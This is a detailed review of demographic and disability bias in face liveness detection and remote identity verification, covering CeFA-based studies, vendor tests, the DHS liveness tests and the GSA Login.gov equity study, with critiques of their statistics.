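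Even if the labels are correct, part of the difference between the networks comes from the threshold. ResNet18 accepted none of the fakes, so its threshold could have been more lenient. At the threshold where its two error rates were equal, each was only 1.9 percent, compared with 0.9 percent for DeiT-S. ResNet18 could tell the unseen group's faces from masks quite well, but its threshold was too strict for them. The comparison with African and East Asian faces is also slightly unfair, because their rates come from images set aside to monitor training, and the team used such images to choose the best version of at least one network.

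Central Asian faces may also be harder to classify in this dataset for some other reason. Liu, Tan and colleagues tested a detector trained only on East Asian faces from an earlier dataset, so both other groups were new to it. The average of its two error rates was 11.4 percent for East Asian faces, 13.9 percent for African faces and 19.6 percent for Central Asian faces. A second detector, trained on a different dataset, also did worst on Central Asian faces, at 26.1 percent, and did slightly better on African faces than on East Asian ones. Unfamiliarity and dark skin don't explain why the detectors did so much worse on Central Asian faces than on African ones, but the lighting or the room in which the Central Asian volunteers sat might.

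The contest results give this idea some support. Averaged over the 11 teams, the BPCER was 9.0 percent in the test that contained no Central Asian faces, and 12.0 and 14.1 percent in the two tests that did. But the dataset paper's own network, which also used depth and infrared, had its highest BPCER in the test without Central Asian faces.

A group's absence from the training data may matter more than skin tone, but CeFA can't show whether it does. Its labels record ethnicity, and none of these studies measured skin tone. A better experiment would leave each group out of training in turn, measure skin tone, and film everyone in the same rooms under the same lights.

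### A correction that depends on ethnicity

Ndibwile and colleagues tried to remove the accuracy gap between African and East Asian faces without a neural network. Their LBP check first raises the contrast and brightness of each picture, more strongly for African faces. It then applies a separate threshold to each ethnicity, chosen so that the two kinds of error are about equally common within the group. The gap fell from 3.07 to 0.75 percentage points, and overall accuracy hardly changed. Elsewhere in the paper, they give the starting gap as 3.41 points and report that the picture adjustments alone reduced it to 1.89.

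Accuracy is a poor measure of false rejections here because three quarters of the test pictures were fakes. After the correction, the check still rejected 6.60 percent of live African faces, 6.00 percent of Central Asian faces and 5.07 percent of East Asian faces. The 1.5-point gap between the highest and lowest rates was twice the gap in accuracy. The paper doesn't give each group's false rejection rate before the correction, so the benefit to real users is unknown. Each group had about 750 live test pictures of only 50 to 57 people, so a few difficult faces could create a gap of this size or hide a larger one.

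The paper also claims that statistical tests found no significant bias after the correction, but this evidence is weak. The tests used McNemar's method, which is meant for comparing two methods on the same pictures. Here the pictures showed different people, so there was no meaningful way to pair them. The counts in the paper's example also imply an error rate of about 2 percent in both groups, while the reported accuracies imply 5.2 percent for African faces and 4.5 percent for East Asian faces.

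Two other results are odd. The team chose its settings using one set of African faces and tested them on another, yet both sets gave an accuracy of 94.78 percent and an equal error rate of 5.88 percent. This could be a copying mistake, or the test pictures could have influenced the settings, which the team denies. Gamma correction brightens a picture without changing which of two pixels is brighter, so apart from rounding, it shouldn't affect LBP codes. Yet accuracy on African faces rose from 92.45 to 93.21 percent when the team changed only the gamma setting.

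A larger obstacle is that the check needs to know each user's ethnicity. CeFA supplies a label, but a bank's app would have to ask for one or guess it from the face. Asking would let an attacker claim whichever ethnicity had the most lenient threshold. Guessing would add errors, and people of mixed ancestry might not fit any of the three categories.

The team prefers to apply all three thresholds to everyone and combine the results, for example by a weighted vote. For a given score, though, a vote with fixed weights is equivalent to a single threshold. If two of the three tests must agree, a face passes exactly when it reaches the middle threshold. Everyone would again be held to the same threshold, and the benefit of having separate ones would be lost.

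They also suggest adjusting each picture according to its own brightness and contrast, which is more promising. This needs no ethnic label and might also help a light-skinned person in a dark room. They haven't yet reported how well it works.

The two papers also give conflicting results for ResNet18. The January paper reports an accuracy gap of 4.08 points between ethnic groups. In the June paper, the average of ResNet18's two error rates differs by only 0.10 points between African and East Asian faces. That is slightly less than the 0.13-point difference for DeiT-S, which the paper presents as the fairer network. The papers use different measures, but that hardly explains such a large change on the same dataset. How a team prepares its data and chooses its thresholds may matter more than the type of network.

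### Fringes and headscarves

Traits other than race and sex can also affect a passive check. Fang's group, which ran the iris study described earlier, combined six face datasets and labelled the people in them by sex, beard, glasses, make-up, fringe, hair length and curliness. Kleidermacher and colleagues summarise the results in their Google paper. At thresholds that let through 0.5 to 1 percent of fakes, one detector's BPCER differed by up to 6 points between men and women, and by up to 30 points between people with and without a fringe (hair covering more than 15 percent of the forehead).

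A fringe hides skin that the detector might use and casts a shadow on the rest of the face. But the gap could also come from merging the six datasets, if most people with a fringe came from one dataset with different cameras or lighting. A 30-point difference is large enough to test directly, by having the same people take selfies with their hair down and then pinned back. If the effect is real, an app could ask users to move their hair.

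Detectors trained on both men and women treated the sexes more equally than detectors trained on only one. FairSWAP, which generates artificial training pictures across demographic groups, also improved fairness without reducing detection accuracy, according to Ntung and colleagues. Because FairSWAP changes only the training, the finished check wouldn't need the user's demographic information. That makes it more practical than separate thresholds, but Ndibwile and colleagues didn't compare the two methods.

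Fang's group also proposed a single score for fairness, which Kleidermacher and colleagues give as:

ABF = 1 − (αA + (1 − α)B)

A is the largest gap in APCER between any two groups, divided by one minus the highest group's APCER. B is calculated the same way from BPCER, and α sets how much weight each gets. Kleidermacher and colleagues interpret a score of 1 as both accurate and fair. But a check that wrongly rejects a quarter of live people and accepts a quarter of fakes in every group also scores 1, because there are no gaps between groups. Buyers would still need to see each group's error rates.

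ID R&D, which sells passive liveness software, found that its check performed worse on people wearing hijabs. Its engineers mapped which parts of a picture influenced the network most, and in one example these included the woman's headdress. They added training pictures of people in hijabs, hoods and other head coverings, which reduced the BPCER for hijab wearers by 20 percent, according to the company's white paper, *Mitigating Demographic Bias in Facial Presentation Attack Detection* (2022). The paper doesn't give the rate before or after. If the 20 percent is relative, a rate of 10 percent would have fallen only to 8 percent.

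### The BixeLab test

ID R&D also found that early releases of the software, which it launched in 2019, worked better for some races and age groups than for others. The company added pictures of the groups the software handled badly and used these pictures more often during training. It then paid BixeLab, an accredited testing laboratory, to check the result. The company called this the first independent evaluation of bias in face liveness detection.

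BixeLab measured how much the BPCER varied between groups and compared this variation with a critical value. Variation below that value could be attributed to chance at the 95 percent confidence level.

| Grouping | Measured variation | Critical value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.0008 | 0.0020 | Unbiased |
| Sex | 0.0020 | 0.0040 | Unbiased |
| Race or ethnicity | 0.0025 | 0.0031 | Unbiased |

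The word "unbiased" is too strong, because the test only failed to find a difference. The white paper gives neither the number of people tested nor the BPCER for each group, and refers readers to the company for the full report. The measured variations are small in absolute terms, but if the overall BPCER was also very low, one group's rate could still have been several times another's.

ID R&D had an interest in the outcome. It commissioned the test, and BixeLab developed the protocol with the company, according to Biometric Update's *Bias testing introduced for biometric liveness detection in ID R&D, BixeLab collaboration*. The result may still be right, and ID R&D deserves some credit for publishing its earlier failures. But a vendor can withhold an unfavourable report, so a published success is weaker evidence than one from a test whose results would have been published either way.

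The test also left out fakes that the check wrongly accepted. If a check accepts more fakes of Black women than of white men, Black women are more exposed to fraud, even if the check never rejects them. ID R&D argues that missed fakes are irrelevant to bias because an attacker isn't a genuine user who suffers discrimination, but the person being impersonated is. The verdict also applies to a product from 2022, which the company has had years to retrain.

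## Asking the user to move: age, disability and facial difference

An active liveness check gives the user a task, such as turning their head, and tests whether the face in the video does it. A printed photo or an old recording can't respond to an instruction that the software has just picked at random. But an honest user has to notice the instruction, understand it and carry it out in time. The check may classify someone who fails at any of these as a fake, even if their face looks ordinary on camera.

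### What each task requires

| Task | What the software looks for | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| Turn or nod the head | The nose shifting against the eyes and ears, as on a solid head | A flexible neck, and a cue they can see or hear |
| Blink or smile | The eyes or mouth changing shape | Working facial muscles, often on both sides |
| Move closer | The change in perspective that a solid face produces | A steady arm and a way to judge the distance |
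| Read out a code | Speech or lip movement that fits the code | Sight, speech and a language the app uses |
| Face a screen that changes colour | Reflections in the same order as the colours | The ability to keep still and tolerate the light |

For blinks, a common method marks six points around each eye, two at the corners and two on each lid, and computes the eye aspect ratio:

EAR = (h₁ + h₂) / 2w

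Here h₁ and h₂ are the gaps between the lids at two places, and w is the width of the eye. An eye that is 30 millimetres wide and 9 millimetres open has an EAR of 0.3, and the EAR falls towards zero as the eye closes. The software might record a blink when the EAR drops below 0.2 and then rises again.

Whether a person with paralysis on one side of the face can open an account may depend on which of two reasonable rules a programmer chose. Suppose one eye closes to an eye aspect ratio (EAR) of 0.05 and the other stays at 0.30. Software that averages the two eyes gets 0.175 and records a blink, but software that requires both eyes to close will never pass this person. Someone whose swollen lids keep both eyes at 0.18 can't pass either, because their EAR never rises above the threshold.

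Asking the user to move the phone closer helps detect a flat photo because a real face's proportions in the image change with distance, while a photo's stay the same. The ears are roughly 10 centimetres further from the camera than the tip of the nose. With the nose 50 centimetres away, the camera enlarges it by a factor of 60/50, or 1.2, relative to the ears. At 20 centimetres the factor is 30/20, or 1.5. This task needs no facial movement, which helps people with paralysis, but the user has to bring the phone to the right place and hold it there.

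A hand tremor makes it difficult to keep the picture sharp. Suppose the phone shakes five times a second and moves one centimetre to either side. Its top speed is about 31 centimetres per second, so it can travel a full centimetre during an exposure of a thirtieth of a second. If the face is 15 centimetres wide and fills 400 pixels, that movement blurs the picture by about 28 pixels. An exposure of a two-hundredth of a second reduces the blur to about 4 pixels but needs much brighter light. Propping the phone on a table would solve the problem, unless the service also uses motion sensors and treats a still phone as suspicious. No published test appears to report how often active checks reject people with a tremor, so this calculation is only a reason to expect wrongful rejections.

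Active checks are also awkward to test. Engineers can run a new passive classifier on thousands of stored pictures overnight, but an active check needs people to follow its instructions, such as turning their heads. For this reason, *A Novel Active Solution for Two-Dimensional Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022) tested its method on only seven invited participants, although the method was meant for the general public of all ages.

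### The first Homeland Security test

The best public figures on active checks come from two tests that the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ran at the Maryland Test Facility. In the first, in 2024, 661 volunteers used six active systems on iPhones and Android phones. No system met DHS's goal of rejecting fewer than 3 percent of live people. The rejection rates for live people (BPCER) ranged from 3.5 to 58.6 percent, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*, which drew on a webinar by Yevgeniy Sirotin, the technical director of the laboratory that ran the test. The testers counted a system's failure to answer as a rejection.

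The median active system accepted 85 percent of live users, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*. Rejection rates were 9 percent for people aged 18 to 45 and 20 percent for people aged 46 and over.

The testers tried the six systems on two kinds of phone, and the BPCER was significantly higher for older users in 10 of the 12 combinations. At least five of the systems therefore had an age gap on at least one kind of phone. The testers found no consistent gap by gender, race or skin tone.

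Chance alone probably does not explain why 10 of the 12 systems showed a gap. But if largely the same volunteers tried every system, the 12 results are not independent, because a few dozen people who struggle with any phone task would raise the older group's rate in all of them. The "46 and over" group is also very broad, so a rate of 20 percent could hide a much higher one among the oldest.

The active systems were better at catching fakes. Two of them stopped every attack, and 10 of the 12 combinations met the limit for the simplest class, which includes printouts and screen replays. Only half met the limit for more elaborate attacks. Attempts took 22 to 40 seconds on average, depending on the system.

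DHS also tested 15 passive systems. Nine met the 3 percent limit for rejecting live people. The median system rejected none, but the worst rejected 38 percent. For each demographic category, one or two of the 15 systems showed a significant gap between groups.

One or two systems with a gap is close to what chance would produce. If the testers used the usual 5 percent significance level and didn't correct for making many comparisons, there would be a 54 percent chance of at least one false alarm among 15 fair systems. But about half of these systems rejected nobody, so they couldn't show a gap. That makes gaps among the rest a little more likely to be real, but a buyer can't avoid those systems without knowing their names.

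### Live users against stored pictures

DHS tested the active and passive systems differently, so the gap between their rejection rates, 15 percent and zero, may not be due only to asking people to move. Volunteers used the active systems in person, whereas the passive systems ran on pictures that DHS had collected beforehand, in good light and with staff supervising, as Howard and colleagues point out. A volunteer who couldn't aim the phone had help with the passive picture.

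Howard and colleagues tested nine passive systems with and without staff help. When staff guided the volunteers in office light, seven systems kept their BPCER under 3 percent on all three phones. When volunteers took their own selfies following on-screen instructions, only four did. In a statistical model of the results, a typical system's BPCER was 1.4 percent with staff and 2.8 percent without. The lighting colour and image cropping also changed, so the missing staff may not explain all of the increase.

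Even the doubled rate is far below the median for active systems in the DHS test, so the tasks or the software that judges them probably account for much of the difference. However, the two experiments used different systems and some different phones.

The age gap is harder to explain. Passive systems showed no consistent gap on the supervised pictures, which suggests that software isn't especially likely to mistake older faces for fakes. More likely, older volunteers had trouble completing the tasks or taking a usable picture. Many people need reading glasses from their mid-forties and would struggle with an app that asks them to take their glasses off and then follow small text on a phone. Stiff necks and slower reactions could matter as well. Small disadvantages would also add up over several instructions. With three independent instructions, failure rates of 3.1 and 7.2 percent on each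 would produce the overall rates of 9 and 20 percent.

Everyone used phones that the vendors had chosen, which could have widened or narrowed the gap. The result doesn't reflect older people owning cheaper or older models, which might widen the gap in real use. But a 70-year-old who has only used Android may do worse with an iPhone in a laboratory than with their own phone at home.

Howard's team recorded the volunteers' ages but compared results only by lighting, capture method and phone. Breaking down the unaided selfies by age would show whether older people have trouble with the camera even when nobody asks them to move. A better experiment would have the same people use one app twice, once with instructions to move and once without, while an observer records why any attempt failed.

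### The phone in the user's hand

In Howard's unaided test, the same passive system could work well on one phone and badly on another, even in bright light. Three of the nine systems show how little the pattern had to do with any one phone being bad:

| System | iPhone 14 | Google Pixel 7 | Samsung Galaxy S22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9% | 0% | 1% |
| D | 5% | 14% | 21% |
| F | 39% | 33% | 16% |

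System A rejected the most people on the iPhone, and system D rejected the most on the Samsung. When staff took the pictures, system D's rejection rate rounded to zero on all three phones.

According to the team's model, phones made nearly as much difference as vendors. The typical BPCER is 1.4 percent, but it falls to 0.5 percent on a phone one standard deviation better than average and rises to 3.9 percent on a phone one standard deviation worse. For vendors the corresponding figures are 0.3 and 6.3 percent. A rejected customer might do better on a friend's phone, but has no way of knowing that, and the app can't easily tell either. The test used only three phones, while customers own thousands of models.

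### The second Homeland Security test

DHS repeated the test in 2025 with six active and 12 passive systems, and published the results in March 2026. It raised the limit for rejecting live people from 3 percent to 5 percent. The test used 645 volunteers and the same three phone models as Howard's experiment, according to *Only Passive System to Meet All DHS RIVR PAD Thresholds* (2026) by Paravision, which sells liveness software and took part.

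Only two of the six active systems met even the looser limit on rejecting live users. One was Idemia's, which rejected 4.8 percent of them, Biometric Update reported, and so would have failed the first test's standard. The other was Aware's, according to Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track*. A third vendor, Incode, reports that its active entry met three of the four limits but doesn't name the one it missed. It must have been the limit on rejecting live users, since only Idemia and Aware met that one.

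Passive systems again look much better on the 5 percent limit, which eight of the 12 met. But only Paravision's also met the limit for accepted fakes, compared with three of the six active systems. The next-best passive system, Incode's, accepted about 14 percent of fakes, eight times as many as Paravision's. Incode explains that DHS publishes the rate for whichever type of attack fooled a system most often, so the average across types would be lower. Still, most of the passive systems let through too many fakes of at least one type, and thresholds strict enough to fix that would raise their BPCERs.

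The word "active" also covers more than movement. Identy.io's entry competed among the active systems but requires no gestures or other actions from the user, according to the company's *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026). By the company's account, the active group differed because DHS tested the whole process of taking the picture with real people. Identy.io's system rejected 3.4 percent of live users on Android and about 6 percent on iPhones, after rejecting none in an earlier certification test.

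That makes the age gap in the first test harder to interpret. If DHS used the label in the same way in 2024, some of the systems that rejected more older people may not have asked anyone to move. Older people could instead have had trouble holding a phone and fitting their face into an oval, which many passive checks also require outside the laboratory. A bank that switched to a passive check to help its older customers might then still reject them more often than younger ones.

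According to Paravision, the second test did find higher error rates for older users in some active systems. The company gives no figures, and it sells a passive product, so it has a reason to stress this result. The first test remains the stronger evidence on age.

### People the tests seldom include

Published accounts of the two tests break down results by traits such as age and skin tone, but not by disability. Even if they did, a general sample of this size would give only rough estimates for small groups. If seven of the 661 volunteers had been blind and a system had accepted all seven, its true rejection rate for blind people could still have been as high as 35 percent. To be 95 percent confident that the rate was below 5 percent, testers would have to deliberately recruit 59 blind volunteers, and the system would have to accept all of them.

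*Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities* (2019) suggested that face software may not work for blind people, who may wear dark glasses or not hold their face at the expected angle. It also said that programs that interpret expressions would probably work less well for people whose faces move less because of a stroke, Parkinson's disease or Bell's palsy, which paralyses part of the face. These were hypotheses, and most of the evidence since then is testimony.

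#### Blind users

Blind people can usually turn their head or blink, but it is hard for them to know when to do it and whether their face is in the picture. Oommen and Sharma (2026), in *Essential, Yet Overlooked*, interviewed 16 blind and low-vision people in the United States about proving their identity to government services. One man said he needed no help with Apple's Face ID, which unlocks an iPhone, because sounds and vibrations guided him into position. But he needed a sighted person's help with the face check from ID.me, a company that checks identities for US agencies, because its cues were visual.

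Oommen and Sharma conclude that such guidance entirely determines whether a blind person can use a face check, but one man's comparison is too little evidence for that. Face ID also has special sensors and only has to recognise the phone's owner, whereas ID.me has to compare a new selfie with an identity document. The explanation is still plausible, and it would be easy to test by giving the same blind volunteers one app with spoken directions and one without.

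People can also fail at the document photo, before or after the selfie. One participant lost access to his Social Security account because the system rejected every picture of his identity card for poor quality, without a useful error message. Another braced the camera at elbow height, took the picture, then ran text-recognition software on it to check whether he had photographed the correct side.

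Others rely on sighted helpers, including strangers they reach through Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind people with volunteers. The helper may then see a Social Security number or an address, so a check meant to prevent identity theft can push people into showing a stranger the information needed to commit it.

The interviews show that these failures happen and how people get around them, but not how common they are. The participants came from mailing lists. One of them, a totally blind woman who used government services, reported no difficulties. Oommen and Sharma also analysed 219 Reddit posts, but most concerned fraud, logins or delays, and only four were about screen readers or puzzle tests.

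#### Faces that don't move as instructed

In July 2023 Pragya Prasun, an acid attack survivor, went to a branch of ICICI Bank in India to open an account. She couldn't complete the digital identity check because staff insisted that she blink, which she couldn't do, according to NDTV's *She Could Not Blink For Bank KYC*. Staff could see that she was alive, but the bank's procedure accepted only blinking as proof, so a more accurate classifier would not have helped.

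Her case reached India's Supreme Court together with one about blind users, who faced barriers when asked to blink on cue or read a code from the screen. *Access Denied?* (Simte, 2025) reports that injuries prevented other people from aligning their faces as required. In April 2025 the court ordered regulators to make the checks accessible, and one of its 20 directions was to remove restrictive definitions of liveness.

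An app could let people choose their task, but attackers would get the same choice. Suppose fakes pass 2 percent of head-turn checks and 6 percent of blink checks. If the app picks one of the two tasks at random, 4 percent of fakes get through, but if attackers can always choose blinking, 6 percent do. The operator could reduce this risk by dropping the weakest tasks and varying the others at random, for example by changing whether the user has to turn left or right first.

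The nearest thing to a count of such problems is *Facial Recognition and the Facial Difference Community* (2024), a survey by Face Equality International, which campaigns for people with facial differences such as scars, birthmarks and paralysis. It analysed 60 responses, mostly from the UK and the US. Of those who had tried to use face recognition in a banking app or something similar, 14 percent said it never worked for them and 21 percent said it worked every time. One person couldn't open a bank account because the app "would not approve that I was human". Another lost time on a job offer that depended on a background check, because two identity apps didn't accept their face as real.

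These percentages are not rejection rates. Fourteen percent of 60 people is eight at most, and the respondents chose to take part after seeing the survey on social media, so people with bad experiences may have been keener to answer. The survey had no comparison group without facial differences. Its banking question also mixed two kinds of check, since some apps use the phone's own face unlock and others run their own software. One respondent could generally use Face ID for their banking apps, but another bank's own face check couldn't recognise them.

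Of the respondents, 58 percent felt that their condition affected how their face moves or shows emotion. The survey found hints that this group had more bad experiences. It suggests that instructions to blink might be one reason, but face matchers may also struggle to connect pictures of a face that moves unusually. The survey covered too many conditions and too few people to separate the two explanations. One person reported that a phone kept telling them to raise their chin and never accepted the result, which they blamed on their small, receding jaw. If they were right, they failed a movement task even though they could do the movement.

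Checks that use light instead of movement may exclude other people. One respondent avoided Zoom because the brightness "hurts and burns skin", and a screen that flashes colours close to the face could be worse.

### Measured errors in face matching

The few measurements on such faces concern matching, not liveness. For *Testing the Performance of Face Recognition for People with Down Syndrome* (2024), Rathgeb, Ibsen and colleagues collected at least five YouTube pictures of each of 98 people with Down syndrome and ran five face-matching algorithms on them. Accuracy was significantly lower than on two standard collections of faces, even though software rated the pictures as similar in quality to others taken under similar conditions.

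Most of the extra errors were false matches, in which the software identified two people with Down syndrome as the same person. People with Down syndrome are therefore most likely to be wrongly refused when a service searches for duplicate accounts and someone else with the condition has already registered. A disability group that tested only a bank's selfie-and-passport check might find few rejections and miss this risk.

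The UW–Madison College of Engineering reports that researchers tested six face-matching systems on photos they had edited to add items such as hats and sunglasses. Almost all the systems failed to recognise people in sunglasses. Amazon's system recognised them, except when they were East Asian. The edits showed the intended change only 84 percent of the time, so real photos might give somewhat different results. Most people can take their sunglasses off for a selfie, but some blind people and people with eye conditions wear them for medical reasons and may be unable to remove them when asked.

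## Audits of complete selfie-and-document checks

An honest applicant can fail a selfie-and-document check at any step, from photographing the passport to matching the faces, but most published tests examine only one step.

The international standard for biometric testing distinguishes technology evaluations, which run an algorithm on stored samples, from scenario evaluations, in which people use the whole system much as customers would (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024, *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*).

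### What a test of face matching leaves out

Besides liveness, the Homeland Security (DHS) tests covered matching a selfie to the portrait on an identity document. In 2023, 1,633 volunteers took selfies with three recent phones at the Maryland facility, and 16 companies' systems processed the pictures offline. The median false non-match rate was about 0.2 percent, or one genuine applicant in 500, according to Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance*.

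That rate leaves out pictures the software couldn't process. Selfies caused little trouble, but only six of the 16 systems could extract a usable face from more than 99 percent of the documents, and three failed on more than half of them. Rotated portraits were a common problem. Biometric Update reported in an overview of the tests that 55 percent of all errors came from extracting the document portrait.

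Differences between groups were small at the matching step. The highest median rate for any group was 0.35 percent for selfies taken under controlled conditions (Black participants) and 0.19 percent for uncontrolled selfies (people aged 31 to 45). But with some combinations of system and phone, the software more often failed to process uncontrolled selfies of men, people over 60 and people with the darkest skin.

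A second round had 1,632 volunteers, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. The results again differed widely between vendors. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that ten of 16 systems met the minimum standards, while three failed to match more than half of genuine applicants. Sirotin, the laboratory's technical director, thought the software's settings might be partly to blame.

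Document checks can be even worse. DHS tested seven systems that check whether identity documents are genuine, using documents from Maryland and California. One system rejected 0.6 percent of the genuine documents and another rejected more than 97 percent, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. Even an excellent face matcher would do little to help applicants whose documents went through the worst system.

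Gaps between groups can also appear before any matching takes place. In a prototype for US airport security, the camera software had to find a face before taking a picture. MeriTalk, citing a DHS document, reported that it succeeded 88 to 97 percent of the time, and less often for volunteers with darker skin. A test that began with finished pictures would have missed this problem. It may be fixable, since face systems already in full operation worked more than 99 percent of the time on average.

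### The General Services Administration study

The best public evidence on complete checks comes from a study by the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs Login.gov, the US government's sign-in service. Between August 2023 and April 2024, 3,991 people completed the study, and Fatima and colleagues analysed the results. GSA recruited participants through community groups, social media and survey panels, aiming for similar numbers from five racial and ethnic groups.

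Participants used their own phones in their own surroundings to photograph an identity card and take a selfie for each of five vendors, in random order. The study hid the vendors' branding and gave the vendors animal names in the results. Participants did not learn whether they had passed. Reviewers checked every transaction to keep fraud out of the results, and the team separately added known fraudulent attempts so that a vendor couldn't do well by passing everyone.

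The table gives each vendor's false negative rate (FNR), which counts rejections at any step.

| Vendor | FNR | Margin, in points | Range the study counts as equitable | Groups outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | 4.5 | 6.0–15.0% | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | 7.9 | 6.4–22.2% | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | 4.9 | 9.7–19.5% | Asian American and Pacific Islander, below |
| Dingo | 15.8% | 5.5 | 10.3–21.3% | Black, and Monk shades 7 to 10, above |
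| Hedgehog | 53.1% | 8.2 | 44.9–61.3% | None |

(The paper prints Hedgehog's upper limit as 63.1 percent, but 53.1 plus 8.2 is 61.3.)

Even the best vendor rejected one in ten genuine people, about 50 times the DHS matchers' median failure rate. The comparison is rough because people at home had worse light and more varied phones, which would also make matching harder. But it suggests that the kind of matching errors DHS measured explain only a small part of applicants' wrongful rejections.

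The vendor affected rejection rates more than the applicant's group did. Dingo had a serious gap between groups, rejecting more than 21 percent of Black participants, but Hedgehog rejected at least 45 percent of every group. Applicants can't choose the vendor because the agency or bank does.

Some features of the study probably inflate the rates. Participants didn't know when a check had rejected them, so they couldn't retake a bad picture, as real applicants often can. Fatima and colleagues also have yet to analyse causes of rejection such as expired licences, and refusing an expired licence may not be a mistake.

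The paper doesn't report how many frauds each vendor accepted, so Marmot may have better software than its rivals or only a more lenient threshold. Hedgehog's result is harder to excuse, since few services could tolerate losing half of their honest applicants.

Jay Meier of FaceTec, which sells liveness software, objected to GSA's choice of vendors, arguing that they typically buy components such as face matching from other companies, according to Biometric Update's *GSA biometrics evaluation raises scope and purpose questions ahead of pilot*. FaceTec competes with these vendors. Testing their complete products makes sense because those are what applicants use. But if two of the five vendors bought the same face matcher, their results are not fully independent.

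### How the study set its bounds

The study compared 13 groups for each vendor: five by race and ethnicity, two by sex, three by age and three by skin tone. With 13 separate, independent tests at the 5 percent level, a fair vendor would have a 49 percent chance of failing at least one. Fatima and colleagues avoided this with a bootstrap, a method that estimates the effect of chance by repeatedly resampling the real data. For each vendor, it works as follows:

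1. Draw as many people as took part, at random, putting each one back before the next draw. Some people turn up several times and others not at all.
2. Compute each group's FNR in the new sample, and find how far it is from the group's FNR in the real data.
3. Record the largest of these 13 differences.
4. Repeat the first three steps 1,000 times. The margin is the value that only 2.5 percent of the recorded differences exceed.

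The analyst then sets the bounds at the vendor's overall FNR plus and minus the margin. Fatima and colleagues call a vendor inequitable for a demographic, such as race, if the FNR for any group within it falls outside the bounds. They describe these as 95 percent bounds, but the recorded differences already count deviations in both directions, so cutting off only 2.5 percent makes the bounds a little wider than 95 percent bounds would be.

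Small groups widen the bounds because their measured rates vary more by chance. If everyone's true rejection rate is 15 percent, the measured rate has a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points in a group of 900 and 3.6 in a group of 100. The bootstrap records only the largest difference in each resample, so the smallest groups largely determine the margin, which applies to every group.

The darkest skin group, Monk shades 7 to 10, had 576 people, which was fairly small for this study. Badger's results may also rest on fewer people than other vendors' results. Its margin was 7.9 points, compared with 4.9 for Wombat, although their FNRs were almost the same, and the researchers had removed some participants from some vendors' results. With those margins, if both vendors had rejected 21 percent of the same group, Wombat would have been classed as inequitable and Badger as equitable.

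### When "equitable" means no difference found

Badger could have rejected 22 percent of one group and 6.5 percent of another and still counted as equitable, even though the first rate is more than three times the second. Such a wide margin reduces the risk of wrongly calling a fair vendor unfair, but an unfair vendor can also pass.

This may have happened with skin tone. Fatima and colleagues note that Hedgehog, Wombat and Badger all had rejection rates close to their upper bounds for the darkest group. With Dingo, that makes four of the five vendors. Suppose Wombat rejected 19 percent of the 576 people in this group, half a point below its bound. It would then have rejected about 14 percent of everyone else. If skin tone had been the only comparison, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 100 tests.

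The same people used all five vendors, so the vendors' agreement is weaker evidence than if each had been tested on a separate group. If more people in the darkest group had poor cameras or dim rooms, their rejection rates would rise with every vendor. Dingo's two flags are better read as one finding, since many of the people who chose the darkest shades were presumably Black. Even so, the study on balance supports the suspicion that complete checks reject people with dark skin more often than people with lighter skin.

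Hedgehog shows a different weakness in the definition. It rejected half of its genuine users but was equitable by the study's test because no group fell outside its bounds. The paper's abstract counts only two vendors as equitable across all demographics, apparently omitting Hedgehog because of its poor overall result.

A fixed limit on the gap would not favor audits with small samples. *Position* (2026), a paper about age-estimation software, reports that under NIST's identity guidelines, no group's error rate may be more than 25 percent higher than the population's. That rule concerns biometric matching, but applied to Marmot's complete check, it would allow at most 13.1 percent of any group to be rejected. Under the GSA study's criterion, a rejection rate of 15 percent would have been acceptable.

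No vendor fell outside its bounds for age, although the first DHS test found an age gap among active liveness systems. These results may not conflict, because the GSA vendors may have used easier liveness checks. Even if they did not, the 20 percent rate for older people in the DHS test would have been within Badger's and Dingo's bounds.

Dropouts could also explain it, because the analysis leaves out anyone who abandoned the study partway, for technical or personal reasons. If there were 400 such people and Marmot would have rejected 40 percent of them, its FNR with them included would have been 13.2 percent, not 10.5. If most of them were older people struggling with the camera, the study would have missed the group it was looking for. Fatima and colleagues acknowledge that excluding dropouts may make the error rates too low.

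### The missing breakdown

The paper doesn't identify which step rejected people. GSA promised full peer-reviewed results for 2025 in *Equity Study reaches 4000 participants*, covering which step caused the most false rejections, whether any step treated groups differently and whether people with newer or more expensive phones did better. A spokesperson repeated the promise in Nextgov/FCW's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024). No such report appears to have come out by December 2026.

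Without it, nobody outside the project can tell how to fix Dingo's gap. If the app's camera underexposed dark skin, the vendor should change the capture software. If the liveness classifier caused the gap, it may need different training pictures. If the document reader had trouble with cards from states where many of the Black participants lived, retraining a face model would not help.

Because everyone tried all five vendors, GSA could also count the people whom several vendors rejected, but the paper doesn't report that number. If failures were independent, all four vendors other than Hedgehog would reject the same person only about once in 2,900 cases, or one or two people in the whole study. A much higher count would show that some people fail with almost every vendor, and that sending a rejected applicant to a second vendor wouldn't help them much.

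### New Zealand's result of zero

New Zealand's Department of Internal Affairs runs Identity Check, which compares a selfie with the passport photo the government already holds. Users don't have to photograph a document, the step that caused most of the errors in the DHS matching test. The department hired BixeLab, the laboratory that had tested ID R&D's liveness software, to check the system for bias, especially against Māori users.

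The volunteers were 148 of the department's own staff, working remotely. BixeLab's *Level B Evaluation Assurance* (2024) reports a BPCER of 0 percent, meaning the liveness step ultimately rejected no live person. Volunteers had up to three attempts, however, and 21 of the 162 recorded attempts (13 percent) failed. That rate is similar to those of most of the GSA vendors, although it covers only liveness. Blurred pictures, poor lighting and awkward poses caused most of the failures. All 19 people who failed at least once reportedly passed on the second or third try.

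The log contains only 141 successful attempts, but 146 people supposedly passed, and each needed at least one success. Missing records could explain the difference. If five of those people never passed, the BPCER would be 3.4 percent.

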